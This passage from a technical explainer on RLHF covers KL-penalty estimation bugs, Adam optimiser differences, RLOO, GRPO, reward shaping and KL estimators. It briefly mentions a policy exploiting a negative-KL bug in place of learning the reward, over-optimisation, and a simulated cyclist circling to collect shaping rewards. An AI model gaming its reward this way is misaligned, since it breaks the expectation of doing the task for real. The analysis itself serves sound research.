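When $q$ equals $\pi$, the second term is zero and the average is the true divergence. The average is negative whenever $q$ is closer to the reference model than to the policy.

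Top-k sampling, a common way to keep unlikely words out of generated text, can cause this because it draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens 45% each and spreads 10% over the rest of the vocabulary, while the policy has flattened to 30% each for those two tokens and 40% for the rest. With $k$ = 2, sampling from either model draws each of the two tokens half the time. Yet each has a log-ratio of log(0.30/0.45), or −0.41, while the true divergence between the two models at this position is about 0.31, if the rest keep their relative probabilities.

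At $\beta$ = 0.1, each token now earns a bonus of 0.04, and a 50-token response earns 2.0, even though the text has not changed and the policy has moved away from the reference model. Tokens outside the top two never appear in the samples, so the penalty does not account for the policy making them more likely. The adaptive controller from 2019 would make matters worse by lowering $\beta$ by 2% after every batch, because the negative divergence is far below its target.

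The forum post *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* quotes Hugging Face's guidance on the top-k case. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier for a policy than learning the reward function. The value model's baseline cancels a steady bonus, as it does a steady penalty, but choices that lead to larger bonuses later in the response still get credit for them.

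A minimum response length creates a similar loophole, because the program does not draw the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. If the policy gives that token a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives it 0.01, every other token has about half its usual probability and a log-ratio of about −0.68. This does not affect the text, because the program renormalises the remaining probabilities. The FAQ mistakenly describes the end-of-text token as having a very low probability and the others as having high ones, which would make the log-ratios of the drawn tokens positive.

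The temperature error from the 2019 reproduction is another case of the same mismatch. Suppose the reference model gives the likelier of two tokens 75%, and the policy gives it 68%. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the policy draws that token 74.6% of the time. Dividing both models' logits by 0.7 before computing log-probabilities gives an average log-ratio of 0.021, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions at that temperature. Omitting the division gives −0.010. If the policy has become more concentrated than the reference model, the same error can instead overstate the divergence, which may explain why Hugging Face saw the measured KL rise too fast.

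Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, also makes log-probabilities differ from one calculation to the next. OpenAI's 2019 code and both reproductions disable it. With dropout on, the KL penalty would be unreliable, and PPO's ratios would differ from 1 before the first update.

Hugging Face recommends sampling from the policy's full distribution, with no top-k limit or minimum length, to avoid the sampling problem. Developers can still use these limits after training, when no reward depends on the log-probabilities.

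### An optimiser with larger first steps

The 2023 reproduction at first failed to match OpenAI's learning curves for a reason outside the reward formula. Both programs used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. A small constant in the denominator keeps it from getting too close to zero. TensorFlow's version keeps this constant fixed, while PyTorch's in effect multiplies it by a factor that starts small and rises towards 1. With Adam's usual settings, the factor is about 0.03 at the first step, so weights with very small gradients can initially move about 30 times as far as in TensorFlow.

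Hugging Face recorded the responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and trained on them with each version. It also wrote an optimiser for PyTorch that follows TensorFlow's formula. After two passes over the data, the results were:

| Change in the policy since the start | TensorFlow's Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of log-probability changes | 0.00072 | 0.0047 | 0.00073 |
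| Mean log-probability change | 0.0047 | 0.0081 | 0.0041 |
| Approximate KL divergence per token | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the variance of the changes in log-probability and the approximate KL divergence were both about six times as large. Changing the optimiser's formula removed almost all of the difference (last column), which is convincing evidence that the optimiser caused it.

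Hugging Face expected the KL penalty in the next batch to be 1.7 times as large, in line with the mean change. But that mean comes from tokens the policy had just trained on. On new responses, the expected log-ratio is the KL divergence, so a factor of six is the better estimate. Even so, the divergence over a 24-token response would be only about 0.06 nats instead of 0.01, far below the target of 6.

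The effect grew with model size. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either optimiser. With GPT-2 XL, the largest version, both the divergence and the score spiked early in training under PyTorch's Adam, and in one sentiment run the divergence reached 17.5 nats. Hugging Face saw this as a sign of over-optimisation.

It also suggested that the larger steps might explain reports of negative KL divergence, because an inflated penalty could lead the policy to optimize the penalty instead of the score. This is unlikely to be the full explanation. If the program samples and scores tokens under the same distribution, the expected log-ratio cannot be negative, so the average can fall below zero only through sampling noise, however large the steps. Larger steps could make an existing mismatch between the sampling and scoring distributions grow faster.

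These details do not always ruin a run. The 2024 reproduction used a low learning rate and a PyTorch variant of Adam with an epsilon constant of $10^{-5}$, the value Hugging Face had used to illustrate the problem. Its 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models still outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released.

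## 2024: crediting whole responses or single tokens

PPO's value model can be as large as the policy, and it has to learn the value of every partial response from one score at the end. In 2024, some researchers tried to fix this by dropping the value model and giving every token in a response the same advantage. Others kept the value model and spread the score over the tokens to give it more to learn from.

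### The response as one action

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that PPO guards against unstable training, which is hardly a problem in RLHF. Reinforcement learning usually starts from random weights, where gradients are noisy and one bad update can wreck the policy, but RLHF starts from a model that already writes well. The paper found that at each step after the first token, a chat model based on Llama 7B gave about 60% of the probability to the most probable token and over 90% to the top 16 of 32,000 tokens. It concluded that the noise is already low, and that reducing it further does not justify the bias that value predictions introduce.

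The concentration of probability is weak evidence by itself. If the most likely token has a 60% chance at each of 50 steps, the most likely response still comes up less than once in 100 billion samples, and the scores of other responses could vary a lot. The paper's test of $\lambda$ is more convincing. When the Llama model was trained with PPO at $\lambda$ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward rose with each increase. The best setting was therefore $\lambda$ = 1, where the value model serves only as a baseline and its later predictions cancel.

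They also argued that modeling partial responses is unnecessary. The reward model scores only finished text, and appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so one can treat the prompt as the only state and the whole response as a single action. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, then needs only one number per response, $u_i$, which is the score of response $i$ minus $\beta$ times its summed log-ratio. REINFORCE subtracts a baseline from $u_i$ and multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the result.

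For the baseline, Ahmadian and colleagues adopted an existing method called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The policy writes $K$ responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average of the others:

$$A_i = u_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u_j$$

The other responses don't depend on the tokens in response $i$, so this baseline adds no bias. With two responses, the advantages are $u_1 - u_2$ and its negative. The update makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, in proportion to this difference.

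The experiments used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, with policies based on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with the reference summaries or, for dialogue, with the responses that annotators had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
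| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Return minus value ($\lambda$ = 1, no clipping) | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but little of that came from treating the response as one action. Replacing per-token returns and a learned baseline with whole-response returns and a moving-average baseline (second row to third) gained only 0.3 to 3 points. On the Llama model, 20 points came from setting $\lambda$ to 1 and removing the clipping, and the method with those changes still credits tokens separately. Most of the rest came from comparing several responses to the same prompt.

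The PPO model used for comparison also looks weak. On the Llama dialogue task, its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, and answers that short would probably lose to most fuller replies. The results are good evidence for setting $\lambda$ = 1 and for computing baselines from several responses, but much weaker evidence that crediting tokens separately is a mistake.

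### Four responses to one prompt

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a similar method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The paper gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It takes up a lot of memory and computation, and a score that arrives only at the last token may make it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. GRPO compares each score with the mean of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

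$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

All tokens of response $i$ get this advantage. The score $R_i$ excludes the KL penalty, which GRPO puts in the loss.

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, with $\beta = 0.1$. Response A is the four-token response from the earlier examples, and the numbers for the other three are invented.

| Response | Score | Summed log-ratio | Score minus penalty | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
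|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 | −0.39 | −0.65 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.02 | −0.49 | −1.17 |

For response A, RLOO subtracts 0.23, the average of 0.58, 0.10 and 0.02. GRPO subtracts the mean score, 0.45, and divides the result by 0.38.

GRPO's mean includes the response's own score, but this hardly matters because it only multiplies every difference by $(K-1)/K$. That factor is 0.75 here and 0.98 with the 64 responses per question that DeepSeek used.

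Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the four scores were a tenth as large (0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and 0), GRPO's advantages would be the same, while the scores would contribute a tenth as much to RLOO's. Whitening over a whole batch divides every advantage by the same number, but GRPO divides by a different number for each prompt, so prompts whose responses score almost equally count as much as prompts with clear differences. With a learned reward model, those small differences may be mostly noise. The update also no longer follows the gradient of the average score.

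Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These gains come from the whole reinforcement-learning stage, so they show that training without a value model can work, but not how much the group baseline contributed.

### What one shared advantage costs

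As Lambert explains, RLOO includes the summed KL penalty in its single reward, so the shared advantage penalizes each token even for earlier tokens' departures from the reference model. For response A, the table compares the shared advantage with the return from each token onward, minus the same baseline of 0.23.

| Token | Return minus baseline | Earlier penalty terms | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
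| 1 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.05 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.76 | −0.13 | 0.63 |

The log-ratios of the three earlier tokens lower token 4's advantage by 0.13. This causes no bias, because they are fixed before the policy chooses token 4 and so shift the advantage of every possible token 4 by the same amount, as a baseline does. But they vary between responses, which adds noise. With $\beta$ at 0.03, as in Ahmadian and colleagues' summarisation runs, an earlier log-ratio sum 10 nats above average lowers a token's advantage by 0.3.

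A program could avoid this noise without a value model. It already has every log-ratio, so it could give each token its own return and keep the leave-one-out baseline. *DeepSeekMath* does something similar in a variant where a reward model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage in that variant is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

The score itself is a bigger source of noise. If response A contains one poor token and three good ones, RLOO raises the probability of all four. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) objects to whole-response scores mainly for this reason. When every advantage depends on one score, the advantages tend to have the same sign, so the updates hardly distinguish good tokens from bad ones. PPO has the same problem when its value model is poor.

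Over many samples, though, the poor token also appears in responses that score badly, so the average update makes it less likely. RLOO and per-token returns have the same expected gradient, so the practical questions are how many responses it takes to average out the noise and whether a value model can reduce that number without adding bias.

### Rewards for progress that leave the goal unchanged

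The alternative is to give tokens rewards before the response ends. Such rewards can easily change what the policy learns. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward design, describes a simulated cyclist that loses one point per step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for each step in the right direction. The cyclist then scores more points by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. In a real experiment in 1998, a simulated cyclist that got rewards for heading towards the goal, and no penalty for heading away, circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

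Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper on which Klassen was lecturing, worked out which rewards are safe to add. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add its change at each step:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The cyclist now loses on the way back whatever reward it gained on the way out. Ng and colleagues proved that adding reward in this way never changes the best policy, and that any other kind of added reward can change it in some problems.

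If there is no discounting and every finished response has zero potential, the added rewards from token $t$ to the end sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, because each later potential is added once and subtracted once. This shifts the expected return of every possible choice of token $t$ by the same amount, so the choices keep the same ranking. The value of the prefix shifts by that amount too, so true advantages don't change under any policy.

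The potential must be zero at the end of a response, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses. If one finished response kept a potential of 0.8 and another kept 0.3, shaping would favour the first by 0.5, regardless of their reward-model scores. Bonuses that don't come from a potential are even riskier. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes.

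*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* describes the guarantee as still valid when the potential changes during training, while *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that it no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. In RLHF this conflict is mostly theoretical. A program computes all the rewards for a batch at once, so the intermediate terms still cancel as long as it uses one version of the potential for a whole response.

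PPO already does something very close to this. If the potential is the value model's own prediction, the shaped rewards are the one-step errors that GAE adds up. Shaping the rewards with another potential can help PPO only by compensating for an inaccurate value model. If the value model had fully adjusted to the new rewards, its predictions would be lower by exactly $\Phi$, and shaping would leave the advantages unchanged for any $\lambda$.

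*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that, for methods that learn the value of each action, adding the shaping rewards has the same effect as starting with value estimates that already include the potential. A good potential therefore lets the learner start from better estimates. RLOO does not benefit, because the added rewards sum to $-\Phi$ of the prompt for every response, and the baseline cancels that sum.

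### Spreading the score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took their token rewards from inside the reward model. Reward models are transformers, which compute an attention weight for each token to determine how much it contributes to the next layer's output. Chan and colleagues took the last layer's weights at the position where the model produces its score, averaged them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescaled them to sum to one over the response. Token $t$, with weight $\alpha_t$, then gets the reward

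$$w\,\alpha_t R(x,y), \qquad \text{plus } (1-w)\,R(x,y) \text{ if } t = T$$

with the KL penalty as before. The setting $w$ lies between 0 and 1. With a score of 1.0, weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and $w$ = 1, those weights are the tokens' rewards. This costs almost nothing, since the reward model computes the weights anyway.

The table compares the method with ordinary PPO and with an even split of the score over all tokens. It shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

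| Task | By attention | Score at the end | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Reddit summaries (6 billion parameters) | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue (7 billion parameters) | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On film reviews, attention-based rewards reached ordinary PPO's best result in fewer than half the steps. On summaries, there was no clear difference. On dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time. However, the even split achieved most of the improvement in reward on dialogue, even though it contains no information about which tokens matter.

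Chan and colleagues found that ordinary PPO became unstable as they forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, while every method with a reward at each token stayed stable. An even split of the score probably helps because it reduces the discounting that $\lambda$ causes while the value model is still poor. With $\lambda$ = 0.95 and a 150-token response, the first token gets 0.05% of the score if all of it comes at the end, and 13% if it is split evenly. For 25 tokens, the figures are 29% and 58%. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would also solve this problem without any token rewards, which fits Ahmadian and colleagues' result. Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for better PPO settings.

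The proof that the method preserves the best policy has a gap. It uses the potential $R(x,y)\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j$, which depends on the score and attention weights of the finished response. A valid potential may depend only on the text so far, and it must end at the same value for every response. Splitting the score keeps the total the same, so the best policy for the total is unchanged. But PPO credits each token with the rewards from that token onward, and here the rewards of earlier tokens depend on later choices.

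Suppose the reward model gives "A fine film" a score of 1 and "A fine mess" a score of 0, with all its attention on "fine" both times. At $w$ = 1, "fine" gets the whole score, and neither "film" nor "mess" gets anything. The rewards then don't train the policy to choose "film", although that choice determines the score. With $w$ below 1, part of the score stays at the last token, so the policy can still learn. On film reviews, the average reward rose steadily as Chan and colleagues increased $w$, so the flaw caused no visible harm there. They acknowledge another limitation, which is that all tokens in a response get rewards of the same sign, even if some are good and others bad.

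*SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values instead of attention, which it considers only a rough guide to importance. Shapley values come from game theory and measure how much adding a segment of text changes the score, averaged over the possible sets of other segments already present.

*RED* (2024) more simply rewards each token with the change it causes in the reward model's output. That output is a potential because it depends only on the text so far, but it may still be a poor guide. In Hugging Face's summary that ended "leave me alone?", the word "alone" would receive 2.10 points and the question mark 2.07, probably for little more than ending the sentence. These rewards wouldn't change the best policy, but the value model would have to learn to correct for them.

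### Token rewards from a preference-trained model

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, took token rewards from the log-ratios of a model trained with DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues also treated as a measure of credit. Zhong and colleagues' method, reinforced token optimization (RTO), trains a DPO model first, freezes it, and then runs PPO with the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 k_t, \qquad \text{plus } R(x,y) \text{ if } t = T$$

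The first term rewards tokens that DPO made more likely. Its sum over tokens differs between responses, so RTO changes the objective as well as the timing of the reward, and pulls the policy towards the DPO model.

Zhong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers. In the February 2025 version of the paper, they also moved the rewards to different tokens to see what affected the results. The win rates in the table are corrected for the judge's bias towards long or heavily formatted answers.

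| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO, rewards at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| DPO rewards at every token, then their sum subtracted at the last | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The three RTO rows have the same total reward for any response, so the differences between them come from when the reward is given. Giving rewards earlier helps partly because a token's return then leaves out the DPO rewards of the tokens before it. Per-token KL penalties help in the same way.

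In the last row, the DPO rewards cancel over the whole response, leaving only the reward model's score minus the usual penalty. This is strict potential-based shaping, where the potential of a prefix is $\beta_1$ times the sum of the DPO model's log-ratios so far and returns to zero at the end. This variant worked about as well as full RTO, so the benefit came from the guidance of intermediate rewards rather than from a better objective.

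KL control may explain why this potential works. At the optimum, $\beta k_t$ equals the change in soft value at token $t$, so a well-trained DPO model's summed log-ratios track the soft value of the prefix, up to a constant and a scale factor. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which would leave the learner with values of zero everywhere. The DPO model in effect gives PPO a value model already trained on preferences.

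RTO's eight-point lead over ordinary PPO on AlpacaEval 2 is harder to interpret because the two runs differed in the size of the reward model as well as the timing of rewards. PPO's reward model had 8 billion parameters and RTO's had 1 billion.

Zhong and colleagues also found that RTO matched PPO with about an eighth of the data. They support this with a theorem about searching for the best response of length $H$ from a vocabulary of $A$ tokens. With only whole-response scores, a learner has to try all $A^H$ responses. If it gets an exact reward for each token, and the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under an ideal policy, $A^{\xi+1}$ tries are enough. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a length of three and $\xi$ = 1, four tries are enough, compared with eight for whole-response scores.

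The theorem makes token rewards look more useful than they are in RLHF. It assumes a learner that starts with no information about which responses are plausible, but a pretrained policy already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out. It also assumes exact token rewards, whereas a DPO model's log-ratios are estimates.

### Where the two sides have not met

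The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Ahmadian and colleagues limit their claim to settings where only complete responses are scored, and list leave-one-out baselines with intermediate rewards as untested. Zhong and colleagues add intermediate rewards and compare their method with PPO and several relatives of DPO, but not with RLOO. Chan and colleagues also compare only variants of PPO. Each side therefore beat a version of PPO that the other would consider badly set up, because its value model introduced bias or its reward came too late.

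One could compare RLOO, PPO at $\lambda$ = 1 and PPO with DPO-based shaping using the same reward model and the same number of sampled responses. If PPO at $\lambda$ = 1 matched the shaped version, token rewards would help mainly by undoing the discounting effect of $\lambda$. If the shaped version still did better, the DPO model would be adding information about individual tokens. Token rewards gave better preference scores in Zhong and colleagues' timing experiment, but that experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct test, because a program can sample many continuations from a prefix to measure the prefix's value, as VinePPO does.

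## 2020 to 2026: the penalty in the reward or in the loss

In the 2019 construction, the penalty is part of the reward and stays fixed for each batch. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss, where it changes with every gradient step. GRPO also replaces the log-ratio with a different estimate of the KL divergence. Many open-source projects copied both changes. In 2025, several groups showed that the two changes together produce an update that does not follow the gradient of the KL divergence.

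### Three estimates of one divergence

GRPO's estimate comes from a short note by the first author of the PPO paper. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to estimate the divergence from samples of the policy. In terms of the log-ratio $k$, they are:

$$\text{K1} = k, \qquad \text{K2} = \tfrac{1}{2}k^2, \qquad \text{K3} = k + e^{-k} - 1$$

K1 is the log-ratio $k$, which has the right average but varies a lot and is often negative. K2 is never negative, but its average is slightly wrong. K3 adds $e^{-k} - 1$ to K1. Since $e^{-k}$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, its average under the policy is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) = 1$. The added term therefore averages zero, so K3 also has the right average. K3 is never negative because $e^{-k}$ is always at least $1-k$.

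For the four-token response from the earlier examples, the estimates are:

| Token | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 0.650 | 0.501 |

K2 and K3 nearly agree when the log-ratio is small. The sums differ a lot because they come from a single sample. The estimates agree only on average, and even then K2 agrees only approximately.

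Schulman tested the estimates on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single estimate was 20 times the divergence for K1 and 1.42 times for K2 and K3. When the true divergence was 0.5, the ratios were 2 for K1, 1.73 for K2 and 1.7 for K3, and K2's average was 25% too high. Schulman concluded that K3 appeared strictly better than K2. The note is about measuring a divergence, for example to monitor a training run, and does not discuss gradients.

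### Why GRPO moved the penalty

GRPO subtracts $\beta$ times K3 from PPO's clipped term at every token. *DeepSeekMath* explains that this avoids complicating the advantage calculation, and that K3 is unbiased and always positive. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's later reasoning model, adds that a penalty summed over the response may discourage long answers.

A KL penalty in the reward can strongly affect GRPO's advantages even when $\beta$ is small, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. Suppose all four responses to a prompt score 1.0 and have summed log-ratios of 1.4, 0.2, 1.0 and −0.2. Without a penalty in the reward, every advantage is zero. With one, the rewards differ only by the penalties, and the advantages become −1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and 1.26 whether $\beta$ is 0.1 or 0.0001. The size of $\beta$ therefore has no effect on such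 prompts. Moving the penalty to the loss avoids this problem.

The argument for K3 is weaker. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) repeats the claim that K3's lower variance and non-negative values help to stabilise training. But a loss term affects the weights only through its derivative, so the sign and noise of its value affect the training logs but not the update.

### The two parts of the gradient

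The average of an estimate $f$ over the policy's samples is $\sum_y \pi(y) f(y)$. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla f]}_{\text{estimate term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f\,\nabla\log\pi]}_{\text{sampling term}}$$

The estimate term comes from differentiating $f$ on fixed samples, and the sampling term comes from the change in what the policy generates. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) pointed out that a penalty in the loss keeps only the estimate term, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling. A penalty in the reward keeps only the sampling term, because the program treats $f$ as a fixed number and multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi$.

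Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The log-ratios are 0.470 and −0.916, so the KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. Language models compute probabilities from raw outputs called logits, one per token. When the first token's logit changes, $\nabla\log\pi$ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the first token and −0.8 for the second. The true gradient of the divergence is then

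$$0.8 \times 0.470 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.916) \times (-0.8) = 0.222$$

Training moves against this gradient, so a positive number lowers the first token's logit and brings the policy back towards the reference model. The table gives the gradient for each estimate in each place:

| Estimate | Average value | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.193 | 0.000 | 0.222 |
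| K2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.050 |
| K3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

Putting K1 in the reward gives the true gradient of the KL penalty. If K1 is in the loss instead, its gradient is just $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias, so the term adds noise without penalizing KL divergence.

K2, by contrast, gives the correct gradient of the KL divergence when used in the loss, because its derivative is $k\nabla\log\pi$. Its average, however, is not the KL divergence.

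K3 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.300. This is the exact gradient of the reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's. The derivative of K3 is $(1-e^{-k})\nabla\log\pi$. The term with the 1 averages to zero under the policy, and multiplying by $e^{-k}$ turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference model.

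In this example, putting K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign. The penalty is 0.095 for the first token and 0.584 for the second, so training makes the second token even rarer, although its probability is already lower under the policy than under the reference model. K1 gives the second token a bonus instead. The sign of the K3 gradient depends on the probabilities. With a policy of 0.5 and 0.5 and a reference model of 0.2 and 0.8, the sign is right, but the gradient is 0.047, far below the true value of 0.347.

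The two gradients for K3 add up to 0.222, so using K3 in both the reward and the loss would be correct. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results for all three estimates in the loss.

Tang and Munos call the restraining effect of K3 in the loss incidental, because all of it comes from the optional correction. With only half the correction, the estimator $k + \tfrac{1}{2}(e^{-k}-1)$ would still have the right average, but its gradient in the loss would fall from 0.300 to 0.150.

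### What the reversed divergence aims at

Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the reference model, so either one pulls the policy back. With a score to maximise as well, they lead to different policies. Tang and Munos give the optimum for the reversed divergence, treating the response as one action:

$$\pi_{\text{rev}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c - R(y)}$$

Here $c$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example of two film reviews with scores of 1 and 0, the optimal policies are:

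| Review | Reference model | Usual, $\beta$ = 1 | Reversed, $\beta$ = 1 | Usual, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Reversed, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine film | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.9998 | 0.92 |
| A dull film | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |

At $\beta$ = 1, the two penalties hardly differ. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the reversed penalty leaves the dull review with 8% of the probability, because it is large when the policy rarely produces something that the reference model often produces. This preserves variety but also bad answers.

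Tang and Munos call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ the reverse divergence, while most other papers use that name for the usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Tang and Munos also consider K3 in the loss a bug, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat the direction of the divergence as a design choice and derive a correct loss for each direction. In GRPO's case the choice was probably not deliberate, since *DeepSeekMath* presents K3 as an estimate of the usual divergence.

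### Later tokens

Over a whole response, the gradient of the divergence includes the log-ratios of later tokens, just as an undiscounted return does:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{j=t}^{T}k_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Even with K2, a token-by-token loss keeps only the first term of the inner sum, $k_t$. For the four-token response, the table shows what multiplies $\beta\nabla\log\pi$ at each token, before any baseline:

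| Token | Sum of log-ratios from here on | K2 in the loss | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

In an earlier example, two tokens had log-ratios of zero and differed only in how much drift followed them. A penalty in the reward gave them advantages of 0.14 and −0.14. A KL penalty computed token by token in the loss contributes nothing at such a choice, whichever estimate it uses, so it discourages the later tokens when they appear but not the choice that led to them.

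Tang and Munos also note that using K3 in a token-by-token loss does not give the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. The loss uses the reversed divergence at each position, but its prefixes are sampled from the policy. The reversed divergence over whole responses needs prefixes sampled from the reference model.

The first test of these points used a toy problem with 100 possible answers and four samples per update. K1 in the loss was meant to pull the policy towards a reference, but the divergence grew, probably because noise moved the policy at random. K3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. With a reward added, the policy trained with K3 in the loss settled on the optimum for the reversed divergence, and using more samples did not bring it closer to the optimum for the usual divergence.

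Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 MATH problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. At $\beta$ = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient reached about the same reward at any given divergence. The researchers suggest that this was because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two divergences were almost equal. With K1 in the loss, the policy diverged the most for a given reward, as expected without a working penalty.

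They then used the KL divergence alone to train the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. This task is called on-policy distillation, and the two models start far apart in it. Training with K3 in a token-by-token loss made little progress. K2's gradient reduced the divergence, and the full gradient, which includes later log-ratios, reduced it faster. Subtracting a leave-one-out baseline or dropping earlier log-ratios helped further. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), also on distillation, uses K1 as a reward and explicitly avoids K2 and K3 there.

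### Training with all four combinations

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison, in which language models were trained with K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the MATH training problems, and RLOO with five responses per prompt, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The reward came from checking the final answer, so the results don't show how the combinations behave with a learned reward model that the policy can exploit.

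| Combination | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
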